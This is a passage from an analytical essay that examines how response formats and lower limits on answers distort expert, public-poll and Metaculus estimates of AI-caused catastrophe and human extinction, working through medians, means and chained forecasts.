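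The institute also divided each expert's estimate for AI by the same expert's estimate for catastrophes of any kind. For 2100, the median share due to AI was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. This is a useful check because it cancels out the error if an expert overstates all small probabilities by the same factor, but it would not cancel out the effect of a lower limit on answers. On a form that started at 1%, an expert who believed 0.1% for AI and 1% for all causes would enter 1% for both, and AI's share would appear to be 100% instead of 10%.

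Even with rapid progress, the panel's 10% for 2100 is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave for the same kind of catastrophe in 2022. A limit on small answers can't explain the difference, since both groups gave medians far below 1% for 2030. The institute asked different people, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. The researchers' 5% isn't comparable with either figure, because humanity could lose control of its future without a tenth of people dying.

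### A public poll

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Elsey and Moss (2024) report in *British public perception of existential risks* that the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%. The mean was 26%.

A percentage format would be expected to produce a cluster of answers near 1%, and many of the people who gave them may have meant something much smaller. But this rounding can't explain the mean or the median. If a third of the sample had entered 1% and meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean from 26% to 25.7% and leave the median at 15%. Quoting only the most common answer would also be a mistake, because it is the figure most likely to be an artifact of the format.

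The percentage format can't easily explain why this median is more than seven times the 2% that the Forecasting Research Institute's college graduates gave for the same risk, because both groups answered in percentages. The samples differed, and public discussion of AI grew quickly after 2022. Rethink Priorities also asked its respondents about a public statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. Respondents who had just read it may have given higher numbers.

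People who are unsure may also avoid both ends of a percentage scale. In the 2026 panel survey, the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while superforecasters gave 70%. In 2022, the public's median estimate for extinction was 2%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The samples and deadlines differ, so this is only weak evidence that the public's extinction estimates could be too high even if the public isn't especially alarmed about AI.

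In some polls, respondents pick likely causes of extinction instead of estimating probabilities. When Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, an estimated 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. In a YouGov poll that offered a list of causes, about 17% chose AI.

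A question like this sets no minimum probability, but it allows only three answers, so it misses anyone who ranks AI fourth. It also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone who names AI may put the risk at 1 in a million and someone who leaves it out may put it at 10%. A bound isn't needed to explain the difference between 9% and 15%, because one is a share of people and the other is a probability.

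### A Metaculus forecast

The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same population threshold and deadline as the tournament's extinction question. In January 2025, its 44 forecasters had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. By October 2025, the forecast was 2%, with 76 forecasters.

The limit of 0.1% didn't cause the median of 1%, because the median is ten times as high. It also didn't cause the 19-fold gap between the median and the mean of 19%, since it can add at most 0.1 percentage points to a mean. The gap comes from a minority of the 44 forecasters who gave very high estimates. The lower half of the forecasters can contribute at most half a percentage point to the mean, so the upper half must have averaged at least 37%.

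The limit is easier to see in Metaculus' question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which covers all causes. In January 2025 it had 1,285 forecasters, a forecast of 1% and a displayed range of 0.1 to 8%. The site's ranges normally cover the middle half of the forecasts, so about a quarter of the forecasts, after weighting, were probably at or very near 0.1%, the lowest permitted entry. The lower end of the range therefore means only "0.1% or less", though the upper end is still informative.

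Forecasters also collect points only if humanity survives, so one who cared only about points would enter 0.1% whatever they believed. The forecasts at 0.1% may therefore include some from people who believe the risk is 1 in a million but couldn't enter a number that low, and some from people who believe it is 5% but chose to enter less. If the second group is large, the median is too low. The rule about medians above the limit doesn't guard against this, because it covers only people whose forecasts the limit raised.

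The site's method of combining forecasts matters too. Metaculus describes the community prediction as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the rise from 1% to 2% could reflect a few new forecasters. Once the site reveals that prediction, later forecasters can copy it. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares the community prediction with a second Metaculus aggregate, which takes forecasters' track records into account. For a fall of more than 95% in the population by 2100, a series of questions implied a probability of 12.16% using the community prediction and 3.66% using the other aggregate. At the time, the community prediction for extinction by the same date was only 0.3%.

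These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because losing 95% of humanity would still leave about 400 million people. But they are compatible only if recovery from such a disaster is very likely. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million. Applying that 22% to the earlier figures would give a 0.8% to 2.7% chance of extinction, well above 0.3%. The mismatch may arise because the forecasts come from different dates and different people. It can't be due to the report limit, because all of the forecasts are above it.

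Readers can also get around the limit by multiplying related forecasts like this. Forecasters on the site gave a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will come from AI. A forecast listed beside Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people at 26%. Multiplying these two figures by the 22% gives a 1.5% chance that a global catastrophe would end in extinction through AI. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 5%, the result would be 0.08%, which is below the lowest forecast the site accepts.

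Even if a catastrophe were certain, this chain would give a lower probability than the direct forecast of 2%. The 22% is probably the least reliable figure in the chain, because it covers disasters of every kind. An AI system that had already killed 95% of humanity might be much more likely than a pandemic to kill the rest. If it were certain to do so, a 28% chance of a global catastrophe would be enough for the chain to match the direct forecast.
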